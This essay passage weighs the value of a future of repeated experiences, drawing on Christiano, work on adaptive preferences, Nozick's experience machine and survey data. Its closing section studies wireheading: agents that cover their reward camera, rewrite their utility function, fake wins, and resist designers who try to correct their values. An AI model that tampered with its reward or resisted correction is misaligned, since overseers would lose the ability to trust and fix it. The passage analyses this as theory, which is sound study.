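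Suppose extinction scores 0 and the AI in the gamble would produce the varied future. A good successor must then produce a future worth at least 90 per cent as much as the varied one. The repeating future is worth about 0.1 per cent as much by the strict present count, so its inhabitants fail. They would pass by the count of someone who thought each repeat kept about 63 per cent of the worth of the first play. By the inhabitants' own count, the varied future is worth 70 per cent of theirs, so they would reject us as successors too.

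*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people think such futures would have little value because they picture a paperclip maximizer. The inhabitants here are not like that, so that picture can't explain why they fail. Christiano warns against confusing concern for an AI's welfare with being happy about whatever it chooses to do. We might have good reason not to harm the inhabitants or interrupt their replays, but no reason to give them the galaxies.

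Christiano gives another argument for accepting some strange successors, based on the golden rule. In his thought experiment, many civilizations face a risk of extinction. Each could avoid it by handing its world to an alien civilization that it had simulated on its computers, after checking that the aliens would have done the same in its place. Considerate civilizations would then exchange worlds, and none of them would have to take the risk. Christiano admits the plan is wildly impractical and calls it "completely insane".

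On this argument, successors qualify if they would return the favour, whatever they think about variety. The inhabitants might well qualify, because they have kept human ideas of fairness. But the exchange is worthwhile for us only if other civilizations would make room for people like us. A mind built to enjoy replays has not given up a world of its own, so creating it is not part of any exchange.

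Christiano still strongly prefers an AI that does what people want, because it would let them go on thinking before they did anything irreversible. This is also a reason to begin with the varied future, since its people could choose repetition later, whereas the inhabitants of the repeating future would never want to leave it. Suppose people thought it over during 100 varied episodes, then chose replays for the other 900. By the inhabitants' count this would score 9,700, only 3 per cent less than starting the replays at once. People who love novelty would be making the decision, so the delay is not neutral. But the inhabitants' side would lose very little by it, while present people would lose nearly everything, by the strict count, if the replays started at once.

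## Adaptive preferences: does the origin of contentment discredit it?

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or alters to fit the options available. If a prisoner says after twenty years that he no longer cares to go outside, most people suspect that he stopped wanting what he could not have, rather than conclude that the cell suits him. If the inhabitants of the repeating future are content for the same reason, we could discount their contentment without settling whether variety matters in itself.

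### The fox and the grapes

The standard account of such preferences comes from *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster. It begins with the fable of a starving fox who can't reach the ripe grapes on a high vine and declares them too sour to eat. Elster uses the fox against utilitarians who judge a policy by how far it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor excuse for keeping them from him.

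Elster doesn't object to every adjustment. He contrasts the fox with people who know their limits and deliberately shape their wishes to fit those limits, which he calls character planning. A pianist who loses two fingers might set out to love conducting. As Colburn (2011) explains in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Elster thinks that people who adapt as the fox does usually belittle what is out of reach, while planners learn to think better of what they have. People who adapt like the fox also tend to give up more than their situation requires.

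Both the fox and the pianist change their wishes because of what they can't have, so Elster needs a reason to criticize only the fox. Colburn finds three reasons in Elster's book and thinks that none of them works. Elster sometimes says that the fox undergoes a purely causal process, but the pianist's planning has causes too. He also says that the change happens behind the fox's back, but people seldom decide to feel hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks worse of those desires. Finally, he suggests that drives shape the fox's preferences, whereas preferences about what to prefer shape the pianist's. Colburn replies with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had more obedient desires. If that wish gradually overcomes her reluctance, she has hardly become more free.

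Colburn's explanation is that the fox is under covert influence, so he is necessarily unaware of what explains his preference. If he admitted that he called the grapes sour only because they were too high, he could hardly go on believing it. The pianist can acknowledge everything that led to her new career and love it no less. In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) looks instead at the resulting preferences, and argues that planners' preferences fit together while the fox's do not. The fox presumably still likes ripe fruit, but he rejects these grapes even though they are ripe.

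### Contentment under deprivation

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) recounts a case that the economist Amartya Sen found in Indian health figures from 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. 48.5 per cent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although the widows suffered more from malnutrition and the illnesses it brings. Women who were used to giving up food for their families had come to expect poor health, so a government that relied on complaints would have treated the men first.

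Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore judge how people are doing by their capabilities, which are the things they have a real opportunity to do or be, such as being well nourished. The widows lacked that opportunity whether or not they minded.

Nussbaum doesn't think Elster's focus on how preferences form explains what is wrong with such contentment. Most children who dream of becoming the best opera singer in the world gradually stop wanting it, often without noticing, and this is usually a good thing. She also discusses an organization of self-employed women in India whose educational videos made women more aware of their options. This looks like a better way to form preferences, but if the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day, nobody would have called the change progress. Nussbaum concludes that people approve of the videos because they already believe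 that self-respect and economic independence are good.

Nussbaum (2001) judges preferences by what they are for. She argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and her project rests on a list of central capabilities. A preference that comes from mere habit counts if it is for something on the list, but an equally habitual preference to go without that thing does not. Elster would want to know how a woman came to accept beatings from her husband before discounting that preference, while Nussbaum would discount it because of what the woman accepts.

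Nussbaum's method may be circular, as Begon points out. The list is supposed to come from wide agreement among people whose preferences are reliable, but their preferences count as reliable only if they favour what is on the list. Nussbaum therefore risks consulting only people who already agree with her.

Begon also separates two complaints philosophers make about adaptive preferences. The fox would be better off if he wanted the grapes and got them, so his preference is a bad guide to his own good. A widow who eats little so that her children can eat more may know her own interests well, since she may care more about her children than about herself, or expect them to look after her later. But her satisfaction is still a bad guide to how much food and medicine she is entitled to. We can therefore refuse to let contented people's low expectations decide their share of resources without saying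 they are wrong about their lives.

### Objections to the label

Many adaptive preferences look sensible. Someone who drops an impossible career goal for a feasible one saves herself years of frustration, and she may approve of the change on reflection. One defence of such preferences uses this reflective approval to judge which are worth having. But it is hard to say how much reflection is enough, because people can approve of foolish preferences after brief reflection, and nobody can review every alternative with full information.

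In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dale Dorsey argues, more radically, that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are bad, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are bad. His claim is plausible if we compare two women who are content to live on too little food, one because she has given up hoping for more and the other because she has never had much interest in eating. If malnutrition harms the first woman, it presumably harms the second just as much, even though she hasn't adapted to anything.

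Many disabled people say that they are happy and would not choose to be otherwise, and outsiders often reply that they have merely adapted. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), the American philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that anyone could use the same reply to dismiss a gay man who is happy to be gay or a woman who is happy to be a woman. On Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences, the reply also begs the question, because outsiders have to assume that disability is bad before they can call a preference for it adaptive, and whether it is bad is the point in dispute. For a similar reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* rejects any definition of disability that stipulates that it is harmful.

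In a later book, Barnes describes many such dismissals as testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for cases where prejudice leads people to believe a speaker less than they should.

Marsh (2019) thinks these objections achieve less than Barnes hopes. In *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, he points out that a sceptic who sees nothing bad in being gay has no reason to dismiss the happy gay man, so she needn't accept the absurd conclusions. Barnes also argues that people have a terrible record of judging how well minorities' lives go and should now be readier to listen. Marsh replies that this argument would equally support hermits who neither want other people's company nor have the capacity for it, and who say they are simply different.

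He is more persuasive about which claims experience can support. A deaf woman is the best authority on whether she is happy and likes being deaf. If she has never heard anything, she can't know from experience whether she would have been better off hearing. But a hearing man is in no better position to say he would have been less happy deaf.

Marsh recommends more trust, partly because the sceptic's argument also applies to the sceptic. People adapt to illness, disappointment and the knowledge that they will lose everyone they love. A century of longer lives and greater wealth has not clearly made them much happier, so they seem to adapt to good things too. Someone who dismisses disabled people's contentment as adaptation should be just as suspicious of her own. Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that neither of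 the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being, supports blanket claims that disabled people misjudge their lives.

### Nothing to adapt to

Unlike the fox, who rejects the grapes because he can't have them, the mind in the one-mind version of the repeating future lacks variety because it doesn't want any. It controls all the space it can reach and could fill that space with a trillion different experiences. Since nothing it might want is out of reach, its preference can't be an adjustment to what it can't have.

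The many-minds version is closer to Elster's account, because its builder fits the inhabitants' wishes to their options by providing only replays and giving them tastes to match. But the builder did this while planning their world, so no inhabitant ever longed for variety, found that he couldn't have it and talked himself out of wanting it.

The inhabitants' contentment could still be an adaptive preference even if they never wished for anything else, because Elster's term covers preferences that people form under constraint as well as those they change. A girl who grows up where no woman reads may never want to read. We distrust her indifference because she probably has the ordinary human ability to enjoy books and would have wanted them if given the chance. But the inhabitants would go back to the replay even after a thousand varied afternoons.

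If ordinary people lost their love of novelty through editing, it matters again whether they agreed to the change. Suppose the crew of a small spacecraft face a three-hundred-year voyage with very little to do. If they understand this and choose to have a surgeon remove their dislike of repetition, they are planning their characters, and Elster would not object.

The inhabitants also pass Colburn's test, because nothing in the explanation of their preference has to stay hidden from them. They could read all of the builder's plans and still love the replay as much as before.

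Bovens's test is harder for the inhabitants, because it depends on whether their preferences fit with what else they value. An inhabitant who admired explorers and wanted to keep learning, yet never wanted a new experience, would have conflicting preferences. The builder could fix this by also removing the admiration and the wish to learn, but the future would then lack several human values and no longer be an omission case.

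Whether a list of goods condemns the repeating future depends on the list. Begon mentions nourishment, bodily health, practical reason and emotional attachments among the capabilities likely to be on Nussbaum's list, and the inhabitants could have all of these. To condemn their future, a critic would have to add variety. Even then, capabilities are opportunities, and people may decline to use them. Begon compares a celibate monk, who sees the value of sexual satisfaction but forgoes it, with an asexual person who thinks it unimportant and whose life goes well without it. The inhabitants resemble the asexual person. If they are free to stop the replay whenever they like, they have the opportunity for variety but never take it.

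A critic could answer that an opportunity is worthless to someone who could never want to take it, and that the inhabitants are therefore deprived after all. But judging them deprived on this ground would require listing the love of variety itself as something everyone needs, and the inhabitants would reject that item. If Nussbaum's method gave them a voice in making the list, there would be no agreement to include it. If it excluded them because their preferences were adaptive, the list would reflect only the values of people who already love variety. Barnes's charge of begging the question is therefore stronger here than against most of Nussbaum's own examples, since the inhabitants are neither hungry nor afraid.

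Among real people, Marsh's hermit is the closest to an inhabitant of the repeating future. He has most human values but no wish for company, and he sees no loss in this. Many people believe he is missing something important, though Marsh says he hasn't heard a compelling argument for that. If they are right, it is presumably because friendship is good. How the hermit became indifferent to it hardly matters, and he may have been born that way. Dorsey's claim seems right about the repeating future for the same reason. If that future is poor, it must be because of what it lacks, so a critic still has to argue that variety matters and can't rely on the origin of the inhabitants' contentment instead.

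### Minds made to want their work

Philosophers have discussed similar minds in debates about robots. Steve Petersen defends designing artificial people who want to serve us. A robot that loved doing laundry would spend its days doing what it most wanted, and nobody would have had to break its will. But Adam Bales argues in "Against Willing Servitude" that designing AI systems as willing servants would violate their autonomy if they matter morally.

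These positions conflict over whether we may make such servants, but someone could agree with Bales and still think the servants' lives go well.

The contentment of servants is suspicious partly because somebody else profits from it. A master who says that his servants love to serve has an obvious motive for making them love it and for believing that they do. The inhabitants of the repeating future do no work for their builder, so their case is closer to that of Glover's Sisyphus Mark Three, a man redesigned to enjoy rolling his stone, than to that of contented servants.

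If the objection is that one being settles what another will want, it applies just as much to a varied future whose builder designed people to love novelty. But people who look for new experiences may discover aims their designer never thought of, whereas minds that want a single experience will go on doing what the designer expected. Anyone who cares about autonomy therefore has a reason to include the love of novelty, but only as a means to autonomy.

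### Patients and the public

Whether contented people have lowered their standards or outsiders have misjudged their lives is partly an empirical question. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger described the "disability paradox", in which many people with serious and lasting disabilities say their quality of life is good or excellent, while most observers assume it is poor.

Health economists have found a similar gap in how people rate illness. Patients often rate their own condition as less bad than the public does. People who only imagine the condition may be thinking of the shock of becoming ill rather than the years afterwards, or of the activities a patient loses rather than those that remain. People are also bad at predicting how they would feel after good events. Marsh mentions those who wrongly insist that winning the lottery would make them far happier for life.

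Outsiders are not always wrong, however. Marsh cites Richard Lucas (2007), who found in two nationally representative studies that followed people over time that long-term disability was associated with lasting changes in people's satisfaction. Adaptation is often incomplete. Marsh also cites a 2011 survey of patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues described these patients as a happy majority and a miserable minority. Yet 58 per cent said they would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, so someone can apparently be content from day to day without much wanting to go on living.

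The gap between patients' and the public's ratings of a condition affects how health services spend money. Economists commonly score a year of life on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Suppose the public rates a condition at 0.6 and patients rate it at 0.8.

| What treatment achieves for one year | Value by the public's rating | Value by the patients' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cures the condition | 0.4 | 0.2 |
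| Keeps a patient alive without curing the condition | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Using the patients' rating makes keeping them alive more worthwhile and curing them less so. The better they adapt, the weaker their claim to a cure becomes, as it would have for Sen's widows.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on what to fund, prefers that patients describe their health and members of the general public put a value on those descriptions. The usual justification is that the public pays for the service and any of its members may one day need it. This justification concerns how to share a common budget and doesn't imply that patients are mistaken about their own lives. Begon similarly argues that a widow's satisfaction may be sensible and still not settle what she is owed.

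These findings give us reason to distrust the horror we feel at an unfamiliar life, but they apply only partly to the repeating future. A woman who can no longer walk may see more of her friends, take up painting and become good at it. Her life then goes well by values she shares with the people who pity her, and watching how she lives could change their minds. Critics of the repeating future already accept that every replay is superb, so they have not made a comparable mistake about how its inhabitants feel.

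Some patients do come to care less about their careers and more about their families. But they are usually changing how much they care about things that most people value, and a healthy friend can understand the change and sometimes envy it. No survey of patients shows how to judge minds that have stopped caring about something altogether.

Patients' contentment is also informative because they could have been discontented. Marsh quotes the writer Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a disorder that makes her bones break easily. She hates her disability but not her life, and she says that a child's bones shouldn't snap when she dances in her living room. She is happy but still judges her condition by ordinary human standards. An inhabitant of the repeating future can't make a similar complaint about repetition, because the builder left out the value it would depend on.

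## The experience machine: what refusing to plug in shows

The patients and disabled people in the debates about adaptation know their own circumstances, but Robert Nozick imagined someone equally content who is wrong about nearly everything that seems to be happening to him.

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) describes a device that gives its user any experiences he wants. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to his brain, and it seems to him that he is writing a great novel or making a friend. He picks two years of experiences from a large library, comes out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next two years, and goes back in. While he is in the tank, he thinks it is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

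Nozick expects us to refuse for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be people of a certain kind, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly, so Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine limits us to a world made by people, with no access to anything deeper.

### The other two machines

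A defender of the machine could try to supply whatever is missing, so Nozick adds a transformation machine, which turns its user into the sort of person he would like to be, as long as he remains himself. A coward could use it to become brave and then plug into the experience machine. Nozick thinks nobody would, and concludes that something matters besides our experiences and what we are like. We might also want to make a difference to the world, so he adds a result machine, which produces any result its user would have produced. If you would have discovered a vaccine, the world gets the vaccine while you float in the tank. Nozick is most disturbed that these machines live our lives for us. He suggests that we want to live our own lives, in contact with reality.

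The argument works by elimination, so if we would still refuse a machine that supplies everything on our list of what matters, the list is incomplete. But each step works only if the new machine supplies what it is meant to, and Glover doubts that the transformation machine does. He imagines a miser who would like to be generous, uses the transformation machine, and then enjoys a long series of experiences of giving money away. Since he never actually gives anyone money, it isn't clear that he has become generous. If our character depends on what we do, someone could refuse both machines together only because she cares about her character.

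In all these cases, the person who refuses is outside the machine, while the user inside is content and doesn't know that anything is missing. Glover calls the user's view of his own life the internal perspective, and a view that takes in other considerations an external perspective. An external perspective may differ because the outsider knows more, as when we know that a couple's children died two years after the couple did. It may also differ only in attitude, as when a keen jockey and someone who loathes horse racing watch the same race.

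### A mind that is its own machine

*Value is Fragile* says that a mind whose feelings have no real objects is its own experience machine. The comparison fits what the mind feels but not what it wants.

In a 1989 version of the argument, Nozick describes a man whose happiness rests on deceptions he will never detect. Critics praise his art but snicker behind his back, his partner is unfaithful, and his children detest him. He wants real love and real achievement, and he is happy only because he thinks he has them. Users of the experience machine are usually in the same position. If a desire is satisfied only when what we want actually happens, such a life goes badly by the person's own values, and even someone who judges a future by its inhabitants' values can accept that conclusion.

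Yudkowsky's mind, by contrast, doesn't care whether its feelings are true. We know more than the user of the machine does, but we differ from this mind only in attitude. Someone could therefore refuse to plug in, pity the user, and still think that Yudkowsky's mind has an excellent life. To condemn that life too, a critic needs a stronger claim. Nozick made one in 1989, when he said that a connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that this is why we desire it. Our refusal to plug in doesn't establish that such a connection has value that doesn't depend on anyone's standpoint.

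The repeating future is even less like the experience machine. Its inhabitants need not be deceived about anything. Unless they are edited people, nobody has to leave another life to enter it, so nothing in it resembles suicide. The objection to the machine that applies best here is that people would live in a world no deeper than its makers.

In his later discussion, Nozick also argues that most of us would prefer a life in which happiness rises over time to one in which it falls, even if the total were slightly smaller. In the one-mind version of the repeating future, happiness stays at its maximum throughout, so it could rise only if the earlier years were made worse. A life that climbed steadily from 0 to 10 would contain half as much happiness as an equally long life spent at 10. Nozick doesn't claim that we would give up that much, and he allows that a vastly greater total might change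 our choice.

Boredom plays almost no part in the usual argument. Glover considers the objection that perpetual bliss would be boring, but he calls it primitive and answers it by stipulating that the machine gives each person the ideal amount of variety. This includes the experience of being cold and wet before a hot bath. The ideal amount of variety for an inhabitant of the repeating future is none, so a machine designed by Glover's rule would give him the life he already has.

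### What people choose in surveys

Nozick's argument works only if people refuse the machine because they value reality. They might instead refuse because they prefer to keep what they already have, a preference psychologists call status quo bias. Several experimenters have tried to separate these explanations.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). He asked American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along, and to say whether they would like to unplug. In one version, 24 students learned nothing about their real lives. Another 24 read that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 24 more that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results for each version.

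Dan Weijers published a larger study in 2014, which *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) describes. Weijers gave 79 students Nozick's original scenario. He asked another 82 to choose for a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Rowland then asked 81 people recruited online about a version of Boris who would be equally happy either way.

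*Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compares the machine with less disruptive offers, including a pill that gives people pleasant experiences without replacing the world they perceive. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), presented at a workshop, reports new surveys. Weijers asked 140 Americans whether the best thing for them would be to accept a permanent place in a machine. He asked another 101 the same question, but added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

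| Study | Choice | Share favouring the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave for an undescribed real life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave for prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave for wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Boris, much happier in the machine | 55% |
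| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A pill | 53% |
| Weijers, 2018 | A permanent place in a machine | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, after family and friends have plugged in | 68% |

If nearly everyone valued reality above pleasure, nearly everyone in De Brigard's study should have left the machine, at least for a life in Monaco. Only about half did, which suggests that people usually refuse to plug in partly because they are attached to the life they think they have. But the evidence is thin, because each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 46 and 50 per cent is one student, and De Brigard did not put Nozick's own question to a comparable group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports only the prison version, in which 13 per cent chose reality, but people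 can prefer a pleasant illusion to prison without being biased. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends his interpretation and adds that people may refuse because they dislike risk.

Staying put can also be reasonable, because someone who leaves a machine after thirty years loses everyone she thought she knew, and someone who enters one may lose her real family. In Weijers's later surveys, the share of people who favoured the machine rose by 26 percentage points when their family and friends were gone in the scenario. Much of the apparent loyalty to reality may therefore be attachment to particular people.

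Weijers's 2014 study also included intermediate versions, which show what makes up the gap of about 40 points between Nozick's original offer and the choice for Boris. Removing distractions, such as worries about whether the machine would work, accounted for 16 points. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12. Giving the stranger a past divided between machine and reality, so that neither option was his status quo, added another 12. On these figures, status quo bias matters but explains less than half the gap, even if choosing for a stranger also weakens the bias somewhat.

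None of this shows that people care only about pleasure, because Boris was much happier in the machine and, as Rowland points out, someone can think reality is good in itself and still give it up for enough enjoyment. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of the 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland anticipated this objection, noting that only one of the 73 gave an explanation suggesting that the choice made no difference.

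His design has a further problem. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, argue that when two options are otherwise identical, an extra good that people can have without giving anything up distorts their judgments. They call this the freebie problem. A woman who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters may as well choose reality, in case she is wrong. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but very weak evidence of how much.

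Attachment to the status quo can't easily explain the results of Hindriks and Douven, since both the machine and the pill would change a person's life. People may have preferred the pill because pills are familiar, or because it would leave them in contact with the world. The pill is closer to the repeating future than the machine, because it changes how people respond to things without hiding anything from them. A slight majority accepted the pill, which suggests that people object less when nobody is deceived. But people who took the pill would still have the ordinary human love of novelty, so we can learn little from their answers about losing it.

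### Reversing the question about novelty

In 2006, Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to detect status quo bias. When people reject a change in one direction, we ask them about a change in the opposite direction. If they reject that too, they should explain why things are best as they are. If they can't, we have reason to suspect that they are merely attached to the status quo.

Most people today would presumably refuse a drug that made the thousandth replay of an afternoon as valuable to them as the first. Most would also refuse a drug that strengthened their love of novelty so much that a favourite song was dull on the second hearing and a marriage was stale within a month. They therefore need to explain why the usual human taste for novelty is about right.

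They could say that people's taste for novelty suits the other things they care about, since friendship and skill require a good deal of repetition and learning requires change. This is a reasonable explanation, but if the inhabitants' remaining values fit together without novelty, the inhabitants can say that having no taste for it suits those values equally well.

We can also put the question to the inhabitants. They would refuse to acquire a taste for novelty, because it would make them want the varied future, which they now rank below their own. But they might welcome a change in the opposite direction, a love of repetition that made each replay more pleasing than the last, since they would lose nothing by it. Because they reject a change in only one direction, the inhabitants pass the test more easily than we do.

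The test can expose a preference for things as they are, but it can't show whether a consistent preference is a good one. A miser who would hate to become generous but would gladly become stingier also passes.

Suppose we refuse the inhabitants' values and they refuse ours. Both refusals may come from habit, in which case neither is evidence about which future is better. Or each side may refuse because the other's values would lead to a future that it ranks lower. Then neither side is biased, but the refusals only reflect rankings we already knew. One side may still be right about which future is better, but someone who thinks so needs an argument that doesn't rest on her own side's refusal.

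### Glover's dreamworld

Glover improves the experience machine step by step to find out which objections remain. His users make their own decisions, and difficult achievements require real effort. A device called the synchronizer connects their machines, so if you decide to visit me in your dream, I experience your visit in mine. People can know they have entered this shared dreamworld and remember their lives before it, so they need not believe anything false.

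These improvements limit how pleasant the dreamworld can be. The designers can remove earthquakes and disease, but users who are free to make real choices can still hurt one another.

It is hard to say whether the dreamworld is real. Different people's experiences of it agree, which is normally good evidence of reality, but everything in it depends on machines outside it. Glover imagines a couple who enter with their three children and then have two more, Ingrid and Ingmar, who are only part of the programme and feel nothing. If Ingrid and Adam, one of the first three, both want help with their homework, it isn't obvious that the parents should divide their time equally. Research in the dreamworld is also a poor substitute for science, because it can reveal nothing about the outside world except what the programmer already put in. Glover suspects that once we know all this, there may be no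 further fact about whether the dreamworld is real.

He still objects to it because he finds it claustrophobic. For the human race to settle there would be "like someone sticking his head into a bag for ever". People value living in a universe larger than themselves, with more to find out than they can now predict. If they retreat into a world of their own making, their present limitations become permanent.

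This objection doesn't depend on deception or loneliness, so it applies to the repeating future better than most of Nozick's do. Glover supports it by supposing that people in the Stone Age were offered the happiest life they could imagine in exchange for giving up all further intellectual and emotional development. From our perspective, accepting would have been a disaster far beyond anything they could understand.

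The inhabitants have a reason to worry even by their own values, because their builder may have stopped searching too early and missed a far better experience than the one they replay. But that worry only supports searching longer and then replaying something better. Once the search is complete, a critic has to say that discovery matters for its own sake, which the inhabitants deny.

Under the heading "Contact and Variety", Glover describes a different kind of variety from the one Yudkowsky removes. We want other people to have projects unlike ours, sometimes even ones that conflict with ours, because we want many styles of life to exist. This is why cloning doesn't attract us. A village where each person repeated one activity every day, but everyone's activity was different, would have plenty of this kind of variety.

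If the wish for different kinds of people is separate from the dislike of boredom, a builder with every human value except boredom would still have that wish. It would create many different people and give each a different experience to replay, rather than fill the galaxies with minds living through the same moment. A future of identical lives may therefore lack two human values, and some of our horror at it may have nothing to do with boredom. A galaxy of different people, each absorbed in a different excellent day, is harder to call almost worthless.

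### Choosing for other people

Nozick asks whether you would plug yourself in. Those who shape a future decide what lives other people will have, and many good reasons for refusing the machine, such as not wanting to leave your family or abandon your work, don't apply to that decision. A woman who speaks Portuguese might refuse a drug that replaced her language with Finnish, however well it worked, because she would lose her jokes, her favourite poems and the language in which she talks to her mother. Her refusal doesn't suggest that children who grow up speaking Finnish are badly off.

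People in surveys seem to notice some of this difference. In Weijers's 2014 study, people were 12 percentage points more likely to favour the machine when choosing for a stranger than when choosing for themselves. But the stranger was an existing person with ordinary human values, whereas the builder of the repeating future also decides what its inhabitants will value.

Nozick gives a better test when he asks what we would want for our children, because parents who answer are not protecting their own attachments or an existing way of life. Few parents would wish for a child the life of the man whose friends and family all deceive him, even if the child would never find out. But they know that the child would want real love and that the deception would leave this wish unsatisfied, so we can't infer from the example what to think of a child who would never want the missing thing.

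A parent can still hope to have a child who loves novelty rather than one who is content without it. That hope is good evidence of what present people value in other lives, and it may reasonably influence which lives they create, but it doesn't show that the contented child would be worse off. Even the wish for contact with reality may have a practical origin. Glover suggests that people dislike false beliefs partly because true ones help them act effectively and avoid unpleasant shocks.

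Nozick ended his 1974 discussion by arguing that until we know what matters to people besides experience, and whether it also matters for animals, we can't claim that only an animal's feelings limit what we may do to it. The inhabitants of the repeating future raise a similar problem. Our refusal to plug in shows that we want more than pleasant experiences, but it doesn't show whether what we want would be good for someone who doesn't want it.

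## Wireheading: when a choice changes the values that judge it

Someone who enters Nozick's machine still wants real friends and real achievements, so the machine has to deceive him. A different machine could avoid the deception by changing what he wants. Wireheading means getting satisfaction or reward by tampering with whatever registers it, rather than by bringing about the things that normally produce it.

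Wireheading is named after a wire in the brain. In the 1950s, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that sent a weak electric current into their own brains. When the wire was in certain places, the rats pressed the lever again and again. Food is usually rewarding because eating helps a rat survive, but pressing the lever was rewarding even though it did nothing useful for the rat.

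Artificial agents could do something similar. A cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera shows no dirt could cover the camera instead of cleaning the room. If it had access to its own program, it could also rewrite the scoring rule so that a filthy room earned full points. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) use "wireheading" only for tricks like covering the camera, which corrupt the evidence or reward an agent receives. They call rewriting the rule self-modification, though the wider definition of wireheading includes it too.

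Rewriting the rule replaces the robot's standard, while covering the camera leaves it unchanged. Rewriting is therefore a bigger problem for anyone who thinks the inhabitants' values decide what a future is worth.

### Futures that create their own approval

If the people who live in a future decide its worth, a builder can win their approval without building anything good, by making minds that approve of whatever is easiest to provide. Yudkowsky's imaginary AI did this when it made its programmer crave iron.

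The inhabitants of the repeating future give each play a score of 10. A builder could get the same score from minds that gave 10 to an hour in an empty grey room. Grey rooms take fewer resources than superb experiences, so the builder could make far more of them. A builder guided only by its creatures' approval would therefore fill the galaxies with grey rooms instead of creating the repeating future.

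The inhabitants of the repeating future would be as appalled by this as we are, since they have kept nearly every human value. They would object that the minds in the grey rooms approve only because someone built them to, but we can make the same objection to the inhabitants' approval of their own future.

Defenders of using the inhabitants' values can answer that those values determine how good a future is, but that nobody has to build the future that scores highest. People could then choose not to build the grey rooms. But something other than the inhabitants' values would have to guide that choice, and the defenders must still call the grey rooms a splendid future if someone builds them.

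### Three ways for an agent to judge its own future

Everitt and colleagues study this problem in an agent that can rewrite itself. The agent repeatedly acts and observes what happens. Its utility function gives each moment a score between 0 and 1, based on everything that has happened so far, and the agent gives later moments less weight than earlier ones. It can change its utility function or its policy (its rule for choosing actions). To make the problem as hard as possible, they assume it can make any such change at any time.

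How an agent uses the power to change its own values depends on which values it uses to judge the future and whether it foresees how it will act after a change.

| Agent | Values it uses to judge the future | Foresees how it will act after a change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have at the time | Makes no difference | Changes its values so that everything gets full marks |
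| Ignorant | Those it has now | No | Doesn't care whether it changes itself |
| Realistic | Those it has now | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

They illustrate the hedonistic agent with a program whose designer wants it to play good chess. It types its moves into a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. After that, losing is as good as winning, and its only remaining task is to stop anyone from restoring the original function.

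A hedonistic agent can do no better than adopt a utility function that gives every moment a perfect score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and each moment counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, its total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10, the highest total possible. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score and is very hard to stop. In milder cases, it doesn't mind being switched off.

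The ignorant agent judges the future by its present values but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself. It therefore sees damaging its own circuits as no worse than leaving them alone, and it may damage them by accident.

The realistic agent foresees that if it gave itself full marks for everything, it would stop trying to win and would lose more games. That outcome is worse by its present values, so it doesn't use the command. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system would protect its goals in this way. Everitt and colleagues prove that the argument holds if the agent can predict the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present values. Their proof doesn't rule out wireheading in their narrower sense, because the realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reported wins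 that never happened.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's success by the utility function it started with, and they admit that the realistic agent's success by this measure is "nearly tautological". This result doesn't vindicate the present standpoint, because a proof that judges success by the original values can't show that they are the right values to judge by.

A realistic agent also protects bad values as carefully as good ones. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function and later tried to correct the mistake, it would resist. If they meant its values to improve as it learned more, it would have a reason to rewrite itself so that it stopped learning.

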